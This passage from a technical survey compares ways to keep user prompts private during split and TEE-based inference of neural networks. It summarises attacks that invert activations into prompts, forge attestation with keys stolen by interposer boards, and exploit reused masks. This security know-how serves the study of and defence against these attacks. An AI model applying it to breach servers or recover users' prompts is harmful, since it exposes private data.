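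Ordinary split inference scored 96.8% on CIFAR-10, over four points more than this method, although the abstract describes the method as having no accuracy loss. Most of the protection and most of the accuracy loss seem to come from cutting the activation's maps into patches and moving them around. Without this step, accuracy rose to 96.4% and the attack's SSIM to 0.909.

In another test, the attacker had unlimited similar pictures, and users had different secret keys that changed how the device mixes and shuffles. An attack trained on the victim's key reached an SSIM of 0.77, while one trained on another key reached 0.19. But the network must learn to handle every key, and accuracy fell to 85.0% with 16 keys. A popular service would have to give each key to many users, and an attacker with enough time could train 16 inversion networks.

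### Trusted hardware

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the protected program's memory, so the server can compute on readable activations without the server's owner seeing them. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs have a matching confidential mode, so the protected program can use them too.

The user still needs to know that the right program is running, which is the purpose of attestation:

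1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that only genuine hardware should have. The result is a certificate, which can also vouch for an encryption key created inside the machine.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the provider's source code.
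4. If they match, the device encrypts its activation so that only the protected program can read it.

Here the encrypted connection ends inside the protected program, whereas ordinary transport encryption ends at a server that its owner controls. The user trusts the chip makers, the published code, and whoever checked that code.

Published tests of confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 found a slowdown below 10% for typical language-model queries, caused mainly by encrypting data between processor and GPU. Sharing the hardware among users can be harder. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) uses "full isolation" as a baseline, in which every client loads a complete copy of the model into a confidential virtual machine. This is expensive for a large model.

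Physical access is a serious weakness for TEEs because the people they are meant to exclude often have it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a cheap circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption in these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so someone recording the traffic can spot repeats and use them to work out secrets. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered signing keys used for attestation. With such a key, an operator can produce a valid certificate for an unprotected machine, and the user's device would accept it. Chip makers generally treat such attacks as outside the protection they promise.

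According to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sold TEE-based inference in November 2026, and OpenAI said that month that it was testing it. The TEE-only providers carried at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers.

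OpenRouter disconnected Phala that month, after investigators planted fake secrets in prompts and waited to see who used them. The breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. At NEAR AI the TEE was on, but an attacker used an unprotected control route in the software inside it to run their own code. In Venice's system, the key for encrypting answers travelled outside the encrypted message, so an insider could substitute their own key and read the replies. Four volunteer reviews of the same code had missed this. Attestation proves which code is running but doesn't show that the code is free of bugs, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services.

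Outsiders may also get information without breaking into the server. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes using side channels to extract tokens from servers that save time by skipping unneeded values.

### Shielding only some of the layers

Before confidential GPUs, TEEs ran on ordinary processors. Running a whole network in one was up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Designers therefore kept a few sensitive layers in the TEE and ran the rest on an unprotected GPU.

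Running only some of the server's layers in a TEE creates a second cut. Suppose the device runs two blocks of a language model, the server's TEE runs the next six, and an ordinary GPU runs the rest. The server's owner can't see the activation that arrives from the device, but they can read the one that leaves the TEE after block eight, just as if the device had run all eight blocks itself. Qu and colleagues recovered most of a prompt from the activation after 60 blocks, so this gives a language-model user little protection. Keeping only late layers in the TEE is worse, because the GPU then receives the device's activation directly.

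Zhang and colleagues measured a different loss at this boundary, the theft of the model. In their setting the whole network runs on a phone, and the phone's owner is the attacker. They tested five designs that differed in what they kept in the TEE: the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1% of weights, a random 20% of layers, or all the ReLUs with the other layers disguised. The attacker downloaded a similar public model, combined it with whatever they could see outside the TEE, and trained the result with a small number of queries.

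When the TEE held only part of the model, attackers' copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those they could make when it held the entire model. With no TEE at all, the figure was 4.24, so partial shielding gave up nearly all of the protection. Tests for whether a picture had been in the training data showed the same pattern. Partial shielding fails because owners usually fine-tune a public model, which spreads private information through all of its weights rather than confining it to a few layers.

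"No Privacy Left Outside" also proposes TEESlice, which separates the private parts of a model before training instead of after. It leaves a public model unchanged and trains small private pieces alongside it, so that only those pieces need the TEE. The paper reports the same protection as shielding the whole model, with over ten times less overhead. This suits an owner protecting a model on someone else's phone. It wouldn't automatically hide a user's activations from a server that runs the public part on an open GPU.

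A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide those activations from the GPU by masking them. Suppose the GPU must multiply an activation of 2 by a weight of 3. The TEE adds a random mask of 10 to the activation and sends 12. The GPU returns 36, and the TEE subtracts 30, the product of the mask and the weight, to get 6. Computing that product in the TEE for every request would remove the benefit of using the GPU, so some systems prepare masks in advance and reuse them.

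Reusing a mask is a classic cryptographic mistake. If the TEE masks inputs of 2 and 5 with the same 10, the GPU receives 12 and 15, which reveals that the inputs differ by 3. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) exploited precomputed noise to recover secret shuffles and model weights, and to defeat checks that the GPU had computed correctly. Recovering one layer's secrets from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about six minutes. They targeted the model and its integrity, but the same mistake would also expose users' activations.

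### Keeping both ends on the device

Cunningham's system uses no special hardware or cryptography. The user's machine keeps the embedding table, the first two blocks, the last two blocks and the final step that turns states into words. For Mistral 7B, a rented cloud GPU runs the 28 blocks in between, so neither the prompt nor the answer crosses the network as text.

Each new token needs a round trip to the cloud, which slows generation. A token took 120 milliseconds (8.3 tokens per second), of which the network accounted for 77, the user's graphics card for 26 and the cloud GPU for 16.

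Cunningham uses lookahead decoding, a form of speculative decoding, to get several tokens from one round trip to the cloud. The software collects short word sequences that appeared while the model worked on earlier guesses, and sends one with the newest token for the cloud to process together. The user's machine then keeps the guessed tokens that match what the model would have written, up to the first mismatch, and discards the rest.

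In Cunningham's controlled test, this raised the speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second at best. Code gained most, reaching 10.5. Creative writing was slightly slower than without guessing, because the larger messages added more time than the few correct guesses saved. He projects that moving the server closer would help far more, giving 15.9 tokens per second without any guessing if the round trip fell to 20 milliseconds.

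He also checked that guessing doesn't change the answers, and the tokens were identical on all four test prompts for both models. But the scores behind those tokens differed by as much as 29 on the 7-billion-parameter model. He attributes this to rounding, which can't plausibly produce differences that large, so the comparison may have matched up the wrong positions.

The privacy test was weaker than the speed test. Cunningham trained a small network to guess tokens from activations, using about 880 pairs, and tested it on 221 more. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and a network can't learn to recognise a token it has never seen, so it would miss many test tokens however many blocks ran on the user's side. The results fit this explanation. With two local blocks, allowing the network five guesses instead of one raised its score only from about 59% to 62%. Results also varied by about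 10 points between runs, and accuracy was no lower with six local blocks than with four. Cunningham correctly calls the figures a lower bound on the vulnerability, and the actual vulnerability may be much higher.

With a public model, the user would probably also have to alter the local blocks heavily. Light fine-tuning barely hindered Politis and Pappas's attack, and Gu and colleagues' attack on this layout worked on fine-tuned models too.

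### Compared with not splitting at all

A user could instead run a smaller model at home, or encrypt the whole prompt and send it to an attested server.

| Arrangement | What the user must trust | Speed | What an attacker gets if that trust fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The encryption | 52 seconds per token in a batch, about 28 minutes alone | The activation |
| Secret sharing | Servers not to pool shares | 23 to 164 seconds per token | The activation |
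| Cascade | Machines not to pool positions | Up to 100 times faster than secret sharing | The whole prompt |
| PrivDFS | Servers not to pool shares, and the key to stay secret | One small layer on the device, three server networks | A fairly good picture (SSIM 0.77 with the key and one share) |
| Split network, server part in a TEE | Chip makers, the code and the building | Near normal, plus a round trip for each token | The activation |
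| Both ends on the device | The server not to know the device's layers | 8 to 9 tokens per second (7 billion parameters) | Most of the prompt and answer |
| Whole prompt to an attested server | Chip makers, the code and the building | Near normal | The prompt |
| Smaller model at home | Nobody else | 39 tokens per second (7 billion parameters) | Nothing leaves the device |

The figure of 39 tokens per second comes from running all of Mistral 7B on Cunningham's own graphics card, an RTX 3090. Splitting the model made it about four times slower and exposed the user's text to attack, and the memory this freed wasn't needed because the whole model already fit on the card. Splitting only makes sense for a model that doesn't fit. He estimates that one with 70 billion parameters would need about 9 GB on the user's card and produce 6 to 7 tokens per second without guessing. But the models of that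 size that people can download and split are public, so the server usually has the weights it needs to recover the prompt. Whether a better answer justifies that risk depends on how much worse the local model is at the task and how sensitive the prompt is.

If the user already trusts an attested server, splitting a language model adds very little. An attacker who breaks the TEE gets hidden states instead of text, but with a public model they can turn those back into text within minutes. Splitting also requires a network round trip for every token, whereas a server with the whole model can generate tokens continuously and stream the answer back. An attested server also keeps the provider's weights secret without putting any layers on the device.

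The case for combining the two is stronger for images. Each image needs only one trip over the network, and a cut after a pooling layer can shrink the upload, as it did for AlexNet in 2017. If the cut is also deep and the network is a plain chain of convolutions, an attacker who breaks the TEE may recover only a blurred or generic image.
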